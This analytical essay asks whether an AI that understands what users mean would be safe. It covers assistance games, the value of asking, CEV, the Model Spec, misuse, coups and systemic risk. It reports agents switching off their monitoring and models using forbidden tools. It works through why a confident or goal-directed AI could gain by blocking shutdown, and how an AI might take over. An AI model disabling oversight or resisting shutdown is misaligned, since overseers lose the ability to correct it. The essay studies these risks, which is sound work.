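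A better test would use ordinary tasks and compare one model with another. OpenAI did something like this by replaying in simulation more than 54,000 tasks that its own engineers had given its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the reduction to changes at every stage from the choice of training text to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

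The halving is encouraging, and it fits the view that much of the trouble comes from what training rewards. But Astra is also the more capable model, so it may have understood the tasks better rather than cared more about what was wanted. Explicit rules don't always prevent the problem either. Schneier and Raghavan mention an experiment in which models under pressure used tools their instructions had forbidden, so those models weren't missing an unstated requirement.

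OpenAI also warns in the model's system card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. A model that behaves better when it detects a test must already know which behaviour people want, so a high score is good evidence that it understands, but weaker evidence of how it acts when it detects no test. Developers have to watch the model at work to find that out. OpenAI is extending its monitoring for this purpose, though the two agents in October switched monitoring off.

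## What a perfectly loyal genie that knows what you mean would need

The OpenAI agents that switched off their monitoring had considered whether to keep it, but then let the assigned task outweigh everything else. Suppose somebody built a genie without that fault. It knows everything its user intends, including the conditions the user never mentions, and it has unlimited *loyalty*, meaning that those intentions reliably move it to act. People who expect superintelligence to be safe because it will understand them are usually imagining something like this. But some of the abilities this genie would need conflict with each other, and a genie that had them all might no longer count as a system without goals.

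### Knowing what the user wants and being moved by it

Awareness and loyalty can each exist without the other, so there are four possible genies:

| | Moved by what the user intends | Not moved by it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what the user intends | Tries to do the right thing and usually can. Trouble comes from facts it lacks, or from wishes that are unformed, conflicting or harmful. | Could explain exactly what the user wanted, and does something else. |
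| Doesn't know | Means well and blunders, like a guest who tidies away papers that the host had carefully laid out. | Nothing that the wish leaves out affects the result. |

The Outcome Pump belongs in the bottom right of the table and Bensinger's genie in the top right. Learning more moves a genie up the table but doesn't move it from the disloyal column to the loyal one. A loyal genie that lacks information has a reason to look for it, and it welcomes correction. A disloyal genie can use the same information for whatever else it is pursuing, and if it knows what the user would object to, it can avoid the objection. Greater intelligence therefore tends to improve loyal genies and may make disloyal ones more dangerous.

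Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, uses "aligned" to mean only loyal. He calls an AI aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant who knew everything about H would be a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples for a person, H, thinking that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get what H wanted. An assistant that just liked buying apples would do the same thing that day. Their behaviour would differ only after both learned that H prefers oranges, because only the loyal one would go back to the shop. A loyal genie therefore has to aim at whatever H wants, and watching a genie do the right thing doesn't show that it has that aim.

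Christiano admits the definition is imprecise. It isn't clear what "trying" means for an AI, and he warns against equating a system's motives with whatever its training rewarded. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic, and most of the requirements below come from trying to define that phrase.

The simplest proposal is to end every wish with "and do what I mean". This works on a genie that is already loyal, and perhaps on a language model that training has made responsive to such requests. It doesn't work on other systems because, as Bensinger pointed out, programmers would have to build that instruction in too.

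### Conditions nobody states

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company did so because, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address.

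*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one such situation. A user tells ChatGPT in confidence that she is pregnant, and in another conversation asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal. ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy, although the user never told it to keep it secret. The pregnancy may well be the reason for the change, so ChatGPT would mention it if it tried hard to make the message convincing. A model that didn't know about the pregnancy couldn't reveal it, so some of the unstated conditions that a loyal genie has to respect exist only because of what it knows about the user.

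In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that under OpenAI's new guidance, models should use a person's history to adjust their responses, but should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request or reveal private information.

Even a very simple wish can leave a lot unspecified. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, where the diamond is. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie to lock it away unless it considers volition as well as decisions.

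Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond he wants, but the diamond is in box B. A genie that knows Fred's volition still has to choose how to help. It could open both boxes, hand him B, or advise him to ask for B. It could burn box A, or quietly move the diamond into it. It could let him make the mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. If it moves the diamond, Fred gets the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, but he ends up trusting his guesses too much. To pick the right method, the genie has to know whether Fred would rather be corrected, taught or left alone.

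### When to ask

No real system would know all this for certain. *Assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, are mathematical models of a helper that is loyal but unsure. A human and a machine share a score that depends on what the human wants. The machine doesn't know what the human wants, so it starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities based on what the human does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the idea to language models, which can either act on a request or ask the user about it first.

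Suppose a woman tells her genie to clear the old papers out of her study. The genie is 90% sure they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to her. There is a 10% chance that they include the only letters she has from her late husband, and destroying those would be worth −200. Leaving everything alone is worth 0, and interrupting her with a question is worth −1.

If the genie acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11. If it asks first, it clears the papers only when they are rubbish, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8. The genie should ask. The answer changes as its confidence rises:

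| Confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −11 | 8 |
| 99% | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 99.5% | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| 99.9% | 9.79 | 8.99 |

When the genie is more than 99.5% confident, it expects to do better without asking. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But if it is 99.9% sure of things that are true only 90% of the time, it will expect to earn 9.79 from each such decision and will actually average −11. The genie is perfectly loyal, but its overconfidence keeps it from asking the question that would have exposed its mistake.

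The same arithmetic applies to an off-switch. In the version that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses, the machine can defer to the human, who then either switches it off or lets it go ahead. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that an uncertain machine has a reason to keep the switch working because the human's decision to use it is evidence of what the human wants. If deferring itself lost no value and the human never made a mistake, deferring would always be at least as good as acting alone. If deferring loses as much value as asking a question, a machine that is 99.9% confident expects to gain 0.80 by not giving the human the chance to switch it off.

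Asking is less useful if the person answering can make mistakes. Suppose the woman always approves when the papers are rubbish, but one time in five when they include the letters, she forgets and approves anyway. This reduces the value of asking from 8 to 4. If she forgets two times in five, the value falls to 0, and the genie does no better by asking than by leaving the papers alone. People would probably be much worse at judging a plan that only a superintelligence could have devised, so asking them would be worth less.

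The genie also can't ask about everything, because a thousand one-minute questions would take the woman nearly seventeen hours to answer. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to weigh how much a decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be when deciding whether to ask. He adds that it can get this wrong too, for instance by not knowing when it is all right to interrupt.

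All these calculations also depend on the machine's model of the person. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* works out the best way to help a user who behaves as its model predicts. In the experiments, a language model plays the user. A genie with a poor model of its user could therefore calculate correctly and still give the real person the wrong help.

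### Wishes that nobody has formed

Assistance games assume that the human already has an objective for the machine to learn. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human knows the objective at the start and the robot doesn't. One human in the paper wants an upright structure and doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces. People often have wishes like that for things they have seen before, but a superintelligence could offer them things they have never imagined.

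Suppose a man asks his genie to make his widowed mother happier. The genie could alter her memory so that she no longer grieves. It has never occurred to the man that anyone could do this, so he has no intention about it yet. Even a genie that knew everything in his mind wouldn't find an answer there about whether to do it.

Some options a person has never imagined are easy to judge. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, and points out that Fred still wouldn't want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips. Altering a grieving mother's memory is harder to judge, since the son might approve or be horrified depending on how the genie explained it.

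Yudkowsky suggests three ways a prediction of what somebody would want can go wrong. *Spread* means the prediction is uncertain, because the person could decide either way. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when somebody would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if there were none. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a wish at a short distance but wouldn't even understand one at a long distance.

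Yudkowsky would treat predicted approval and predicted objection differently. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He says this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, the genie shouldn't alter the mother's memory if it predicts that her son would eventually object, but predicting that he would eventually approve isn't enough reason to go ahead. When the uncertainty is too great, a newly built AI should stop guessing and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way.

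This is sensible when doing nothing is fairly safe. But a genie that never acts on an option until people understand it would also withhold cures they would have been glad to have. The new Model Spec relies more on asking. Mowshowitz reports that under it, a model that sees an opportunity the user might want should check with them. The son would then hear about the memory treatment and form a wish, though how the genie describes the treatment could determine what he wishes for.

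### Now, on reflection or later

People who do have a wish may change their minds after thinking about it. The Model Spec's example is somebody who wants to send an angry email but might regret it. OpenAI doesn't want a model that just follows the literal instruction, but it also objects to one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. The model should tell the user they may regret sending the email and help them think about it. If the user still wants to send it, the model shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

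Yudkowsky agrees about how people should treat each other. If a friend says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", others should accept that, because people are bad at predicting one another's considered wishes and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. But he refuses to extend the rule to genies, because "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred tells it to stop arguing and obey.

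Yudkowsky is right that the stakes are different, since a bad wish could kill the person who made it, while a bad email leads to an apology. But his reasons for restraint between friends would also apply to a genie until someone showed that its predictions were reliable and that it was not inclined to interfere. It is hard to see how anyone could check the long-distance predictions, which by definition make no sense to the person they are about.

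One compromise would let people overrule the genie about emails but not about anything deadly or irreversible. The Spec does something similar by setting firm safety limits that users can't remove. Somebody still has to decide where the limits go, and beyond them the genie obeys whoever set them instead of its user.

A person's wishes can also conflict over time even if she learns nothing new. Suppose a smoker tells the genie at noon to hide her cigarettes and not return them before morning, whatever she says. At ten that night she orders it to hand them over. Both instructions are sincere, and she foresaw the second when she gave the first. Loyalty doesn't determine which one to follow. The genie needs a rule about when people may bind their later selves, and people disagree about what that rule should be.

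### Changing the user to fit the wish

A genie can make people's wishes match the world by changing the world or by changing the people, and changing the people may be easier. Suppose a man wants to learn the violin. His genie has an even chance of teaching him well, and success would be worth 10 to him, so trying is worth 5 on average. Watching films is worth 3 to him. But if the genie spends a month making films seem more exciting and the violin more tedious, his tastes will change and films will be worth 8, which is more than the 5 he could expect from trying to learn the violin.

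A genie that tries to satisfy whatever tastes the wisher ends up with will change his tastes, because the films would then score 8 and the violin only 5. A genie that judges by his original tastes will teach him the violin, because by those tastes it scores 5 and the films score 3. Both could claim to be loyal to his wishes, but he would rate the first more highly, since he would sincerely report that he was happy with his films.

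The usual mathematical models leave out the possibility that an assistant could make its job easier by changing what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, allows a person's preferences to differ from one round to the next, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the game begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. This simplification is useful for proving theorems.

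An obvious fix is to judge the genie by the wishes the user would have had without its influence, much as the Scientist AI would forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This would also exclude influence that people want. If the man tries the violin for a month and discovers that he hates it, a genie loyal to his original wish would keep sending him to lessons. The genie has to help him learn about himself without steering him, and nobody has precisely defined the difference. It could also mislead him without meaning to, by offering a persuasive but wrong argument that it sincerely believed.

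The Model Spec addresses this through a value OpenAI calls human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That would rule out disparaging the violin to make success easier. It is less helpful for deciding how enthusiastically to describe a violin lesson to someone who might enjoy it.

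### What the user would want to know

A user can correct a genie only if they know what it is doing. Fred can't object to the genie moving his diamond if he never finds out. A loyal genie therefore has to tell people things they haven't asked about, including things that may lead them to cancel the wish.

The genie can't tell the user everything, because a large plan might have thousands of side effects. One possible rule is to report whatever has a good chance of changing the user's mind. A genie clearing out the study should mention the letters but needn't list the old gas bills. To apply this rule, the genie must predict how the user will react to each fact, which is the same skill it would need to get a bad plan approved. Only its loyalty keeps it from using the skill that way, so its reports aren't independent evidence that it is loyal.

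OpenAI wants its models to report evidence of their own misalignment and to say when they disagree with a decision. It has also expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, but Mowshowitz points out that the rule on side effects now ranks lower in the Spec, at a level where users can explicitly override it. That makes sense for a user who doesn't want to be told about temporary files, but it is less reassuring when the side effects would fall on other people.

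### Loyalty in a more capable genie

The genie also has to stay loyal as it becomes more capable. A helper may share the user's aims, or may help because it gets something in return. The second kind can look just as loyal for years, but has no reason to continue once it can get what it wants without the user, and a superintelligence might reach that point quickly.

Sincere loyalty can also fail as the genie learns more. In an essay on safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI that has learned not to lie while understanding the world in roughly Newtonian terms. If it later adopts a view as different as quantum mechanics, its old concept of lying may no longer apply in the same way. The same could happen to its concept of what the user intends. A genie that understood its user's brain in complete detail might find hundreds of competing processes and nothing it recognised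 as an intention.

More capable systems also find more ways around a rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, accepts that language models are good at doing what people mean and that this helps, but doubts that it will be enough once systems are much more capable and follow their principles to extreme conclusions. It compares the danger to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots reason from their rules to results nobody asked for.

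Finally, a genie may build its own successor. Christiano says one mistake an aligned AI could make is to try to build another aligned AI and fail. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing its loyalty on intact, the chance that loyalty would survive a hundred generations would be about 37%.

### How the proposals differ

The most ambitious answer to these problems is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that the first superintelligence should work out and carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act where these wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

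He presented it as a way to ask what people want, not as a final arrangement. If people's extrapolated wishes were that the world not be run on extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself with something else or shut down. He also acknowledged that the idea was provisional, noting in the text that parts of it had become obsolete within two days.

The main proposals serve different people and follow different versions of their wishes:

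| Proposal | Whose wishes | Which wishes | When unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do what I mean" | The speaker's | What the speaker meant by the words | Doesn't specify |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity's | What people would want after learning and growing | Hold back, call a programmer or shut down |
| Intent alignment | The operator's | What the operator wants, as far as the AI can tell | Ask if the decision justifies the interruption |
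| Assistance games | One human player's | An objective the human already knows | Ask if the expected benefit exceeds the cost |
| Model Spec | Users' and developers', within OpenAI's limits | What they intend, with help to reconsider | Check, or offer a safer alternative |

Only extrapolated volition fully covers options that nobody has imagined, but no one knows how to calculate it, and people would find it hard to recognise a wrong result. Christiano deliberately leaves out the question of which wishes are right because he thinks it is less urgent and needs different methods. Assistance games are the most precise approach because they assume that the human has a definite objective.

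The Model Spec is the only one of these that a company is trying to put into widely used products. Newsroom America quotes OpenAI as saying that "faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of this approach". The other four values are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way. Mowshowitz finds the values unobjectionable but often in conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

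### Loyalty and agency

All of these proposals except the bare phrase "do what I mean" give the system a goal, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to make superintelligence safe by leaving out goals. A loyal genie favours the states of the world that its user wants, so it is goal-directed in LawZero's sense. If it is also highly intelligent and can take many different actions, it is an agent.

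The earlier remedies for the mindless genie required people either to put everything into the wish, which could take an enormous amount of information, or to check each result, which works only for results they can judge. A loyal genie requires neither, but making a genie loyal means giving it a goal.

Commercial products already combine the two. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "always-on agents" that accept goals from users and take on continuing responsibilities. OpenAI advertises a model built to understand what the user means, but it also runs a separate check before the agents act, so it evidently doesn't rely on understanding alone.

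A genie that adopts its user's goals can still have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a woman wants her family's company to flourish for fifty years, and her genie wants this for her. Switching the genie off would make the company's success less likely, so the genie has a reason to prevent it. Carlsmith observes that the classic argument for expecting AI to seize power applies about as strongly to an AI with perfect long-term values, which by that argument would also take over but then use its power well.

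A perfect genie, with full awareness, would take into account that the woman also wants to stay in charge. But a genie that gave slightly too little weight to her control might still decide that fifty years of success were worth more. The example of the papers suggests that it might also be too confident to ask her.

### Loyalty for one task at a time

One reply is to limit how long the genie's loyalty lasts. A genie in Bostrom's sense carries out a command and then waits for the next one, so its goal could end when the task does. It would not care what happened to its user or itself afterwards.

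Carlsmith gives a more careful version. He wants an AI to check whether each possible action follows its instructions, and to reject those that don't. The AI isn't trying to maximise the amount of instruction-following in the world, or even its own, so it shuts down if its user orders it to, even though it will then follow no more instructions. It may pursue an outcome with great determination when told to, but only because following the instruction consists of doing so. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. A new instruction changes the AI's aim, and separate copies can have different aims.

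Limiting how long a genie cares would remove much of its reason to resist being switched off. But to respect its user's unstated conditions, it would still need to take account of nearly everything that matters to her, even if only for an afternoon. A genie that cared only about clearing the study would throw out the letters.

Carlsmith accepts that people will also want AI systems to do tasks that take years, such as making them money over the next decade. The instructions would have to forbid the system from resisting shutdown or preventing its user from changing the instructions, even if obeying meant making less money. He expects the long-term aim to conflict with these limits, because the system could further the aim by finding ways around them.

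### Reasonable compliance

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard faculty member, argues that an AI should comply with a detailed specification rather than have human welfare as its main objective. Where the specification is clear, the AI should follow it exactly. Otherwise, it should follow it in the spirit that ordinary people, such as a jury, would consider reasonable. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that could allow a dictatorship. The essay calls for an AI that is clever enough to notice such a contradiction but too reasonable to act on it.

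OpenAI similarly writes, in an explanation of its approach to the Model Spec, that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people. The October revision also removed an instruction to love humanity, along with much of the guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks removing that instruction was a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

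*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* acknowledges that compliance would rule out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't treat it as an attack. It would also rule out an AI version of John Brown, the American abolitionist, whose views on slavery were in the minority in his time. The author accepts this loss so that people remain the ones who write the rules and decide when to break them. The essay also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make compliance reliable enough for high-stakes situations.

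This only partly answers the worry about agency. The system still optimises whatever objective somebody gives it, so it is goal-directed while it works, but it has no lasting goal of its own that could outweigh its instructions. The jury test also has the same limits as Schneier and Raghavan's reasonable person. Jurors could easily say whether ChatGPT should have mentioned the pregnancy, but they might be as unsure as the son about altering his mother's memory.

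### How human-like safe motives must be

Carlsmith wrote his essay in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that training will give AI systems strange, inhuman drives with catastrophic results. He accepts that such drives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued its own long-term vision of the world as hard as it could, because any small error in its values would matter enormously. But he doesn't think people should build such a system. In his view, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could have fairly alien motives and still be safe, as long as those motives led it to refuse in the situations it actually met.

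Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. A program that identifies cats can misclassify altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats as people do, but it can still be right about nearly every cat it comes across. Finding the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because the search will exploit any flaw in how the program identifies cats. He thinks refusing a forbidden action is more like recognising a cat than finding the most cat-like image. An honest person makes sure an act is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest act available.

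He gives the example of an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. This AI might never encounter a case where the difference matters. Two honest people can also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is about to deceive us.

The distinction between refusing and maximising is helpful, but a strong search can weaken it. Suppose an AI looks through a million profitable plans and keeps those that pass its test of schmonesty. If the dishonest plans that pass the test tend to be more profitable, picking the most profitable plan will favour them, even though nothing is maximising schmonesty. This also happened in the earlier example, where answers had to pass a safety check before a program ranked them by score. Carlsmith calls the general problem one of the two biggest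 for his approach. The other is giving the prohibitions the right weight. With too little weight, the AI will break them when enough is at stake, and with too much, it will be too cautious to be useful.

He also takes seriously the possibility that very intelligent minds strongly tend to pursue their own ends, and that people who wanted obedient ones would always be working against this. His hopes rest mainly on systems of intermediate ability. If these follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do, he thinks they could help people a great deal, including with making later systems safe. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human AI systems to turn down chances to take power, and says anyone who has to do so should move to a different arrangement quickly.

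## When the wish is granted exactly as intended

If somebody overcomes all these difficulties and a superintelligence does exactly what its user means, any remaining danger comes from what people ask for. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that this was always the fundamental problem. He thinks people argue too much about whether such a system would escape human control, and that the main issue is how much power it gives whoever uses it.

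Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but he lists some candidates. Mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, might spread unchecked because immune systems wouldn't recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards them recently explained the danger publicly and stopped. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, though the material for one is still hard to get.

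If such a recipe exists, a superintelligence that speeds up science would probably find it sooner than people would. Nielsen assumes a system that can also act in the physical world, so his argument isn't specifically about systems without goals. But much of it applies to them too, because a recipe is information, and an oracle with no preferences could give it to anyone who asked.

Nielsen doubts that having the system refuse dangerous requests will be a lasting remedy, because useful and dangerous knowledge are so closely linked. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. Militaries and some open-source developers will want fewer refusals than a consumer company does. Refusals are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing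 pandemic agents.

Few people want to end the world, but some do. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse and then tried to start one. By one historian's account, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Groups like this have mostly lacked competence, which a superintelligence could provide. Nielsen adds that many more people want power over others, and that competition between them could push everyone towards more dangerous weapons.

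### Whether alignment makes this worse

Nielsen's most contentious claim is that alignment work can bring the danger closer. His main example is training on human feedback, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers want systems that behave well, but customers don't pay to stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

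He compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs it but will swim badly after training nothing else. He advises people to work on whatever the market neglects, such as new institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

The historical claim is hard to test, since the race might have started anyway. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also objected that if a single superintelligence dominated the world, its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, which companies will fund without anyone's help. This seems right for faults that customers notice, but less convincing for a fault that appears only when a system is powerful enough to do without its users, because no customer can check for that beforehand.

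Alignment in Christiano's sense doesn't protect against a harmful wish, because it makes a system more useful to a murderer as well as to a doctor. Protection has to come from limits users can't remove, like OpenAI's, or from restricted access, which LawZero expects its Scientist AI to need.

### People can supply the agency

Carlsmith's argument that AI could seize power concerns systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. *Strategic awareness* means having a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining or losing power. A system with all three could work out that more power would help with almost any objective.

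A system with only the first property poses no danger of this kind by itself, but a person can provide the other two. For example, a state intelligence agency might have a system that is very good at breaking into computers and writing propaganda but has no projects of its own. The agency's staff choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and judge how a rival will respond. The system does the work that people would find too hard or do too slowly. The agency may end up in control of a foreign government even though every component works as its makers intended.

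Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale example of a system with no aims of its own doing the damage its users intended. The worm was sophisticated, but people spent years on the planning and intelligence behind it. Such operations have been rare because few organisations can spend years on one. A more capable system could do most of that work while still leaving every decision to its users.

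This route to catastrophe could become possible earlier than the one Carlsmith describes because it requires less of the machine, but it isn't necessarily as severe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a disaster, even one on the scale of a civilisation, from extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and they insist that each further step needs its own argument. An agency using AI to topple a government would be terrible, but people might still recover. For the loss to be permanent, the agency would also have to prevent everyone else from ever reversing it.

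### The number of people who hold the power

Even if nearly everyone is trustworthy, the total risk depends on how many people have a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Here is an example with invented numbers. Each holder has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the holders act independently, and nothing stops them. With 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

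1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>1,000</sup> = 9.5%.

With 100,000 holders it is over 99.9%, although no individual has become any more dangerous.

Defences change the result. Suppose they stop a fixed share of attempts, each independently of the others:

| Holders | No defence | 99% of attempts stopped | 99.9% of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
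| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 1% |

Cutting the number of holders from 100,000 to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as stopping 99% of attempts, and doing both lowers the yearly risk to 0.1%.

An average of 0.01% can also hide large differences between people. Perhaps one holder in 10,000 is determined to cause a catastrophe and the rest never would. A group of 100,000 holders would then include about ten such people. If a background check caught 90% of them, about one would get through on average, and there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. A check that caught 99% would reduce this chance to 9.5%.

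A defence's chances of stopping different attempts aren't always independent either. If a vaccine works against an engineered virus, it works no matter who releases it. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping every attempt and a 1% chance of stopping none, the risk with 100,000 holders is about 1% in the first year and still about 1% over ten years. A defence that instead stops each attempt with 99% probability leaves a 63% risk over ten years, because each new attempt is another chance for it to fail. The first kind is much better if it exists, but it can turn into the second once attackers look for ways round it.

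### A few people with exclusive access

A small group with sole use of a superintelligence could take control of everyone else, which is a reason not to have as few holders as possible, even though the table makes that look best. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) examines this danger. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. A plotter would not need these people if loyal AI systems could do all their work.

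Exclusive access could therefore make each holder more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only five groups have a superintelligence and that each has a 2% chance per year of trying to seize power with it. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is 9.6%, about the same as the risk of catastrophe from 1,000 holders at 0.01% each. Whether restriction helps overall depends on how much it tempts the people who keep access and on who can watch them.

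Withholding agency from the AI gives real protection against plots that need many people. If the system only prints plans, a plotter still has to find people to carry them out, and those people can refuse or call the police. Withholding agency gives much less protection against a recipe for ruin, which by definition a few people could follow without help.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes that if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person the power, this would suggest alignment was working. But the commenter thinks such an attempt would also make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use people to control it, so a plotter who overestimated its loyalty could lose the country to it.

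Power can also become concentrated without anyone plotting it. If a few companies own the systems that do most of the valuable work, income and political influence may flow to them over many years. People who rely on those systems for news and advice may find it harder to notice the change or agree on a response.

### Good wishes with bad joint effects

The last example doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls such dangers systemic, meaning that they arise from how AI fits into society and that "no single actor intended" them. Besides the concentration of power, it lists mass unemployment, the loss of skills people no longer practise, and locking in today's values before people have had time to improve them.

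Financial markets provide a simple illustration. Suppose 100 investment funds hold the same asset after some worrying news, and each asks its own honest oracle whether to sell. A fund's loss depends on what the others do:

| | The other funds hold | The other funds sell |
|---|---|---|
| This fund holds | 2% | 40% |
| This fund sells | 1% | 20% |

A fund loses less by selling, whatever the other funds do, so every oracle correctly recommends selling. All the funds sell and lose 20%, when they could have lost only 2% if they had all held. Each manager intended to protect clients' savings and got the best available advice. A more loyal or better informed oracle would give the same answer, because the larger loss comes from how the managers' wishes interact.

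Something similar may have happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably helped to wipe more than a trillion dollars off the value of shares in 36 minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Rules like this can solve problems that no fund could solve alone, because they apply to everyone.

Other joint effects are slower, with no obvious moment to intervene. A mayor who lets an AI system draw up the city budget may get a better budget. If every mayor, judge and parent makes a similar choice for equally good reasons, people could gradually lose the ability to make such decisions and the institutions for taking them back. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace a system. To stay in charge, people would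 have to maintain those means even when they didn't immediately need them.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

All of this assumes that AI greatly increases a person's power. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best public test of this in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters off.

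The models made no significant difference to the main result, with four of the 77 people with AI completing the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

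This trial is unusually relevant to systems without agency because the models only gave advice and people did all the physical work. It shows that a good adviser may add little when the person can't carry out the advice or tell when it is wrong. The models often recommended incorrect materials, and novices who consulted them more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

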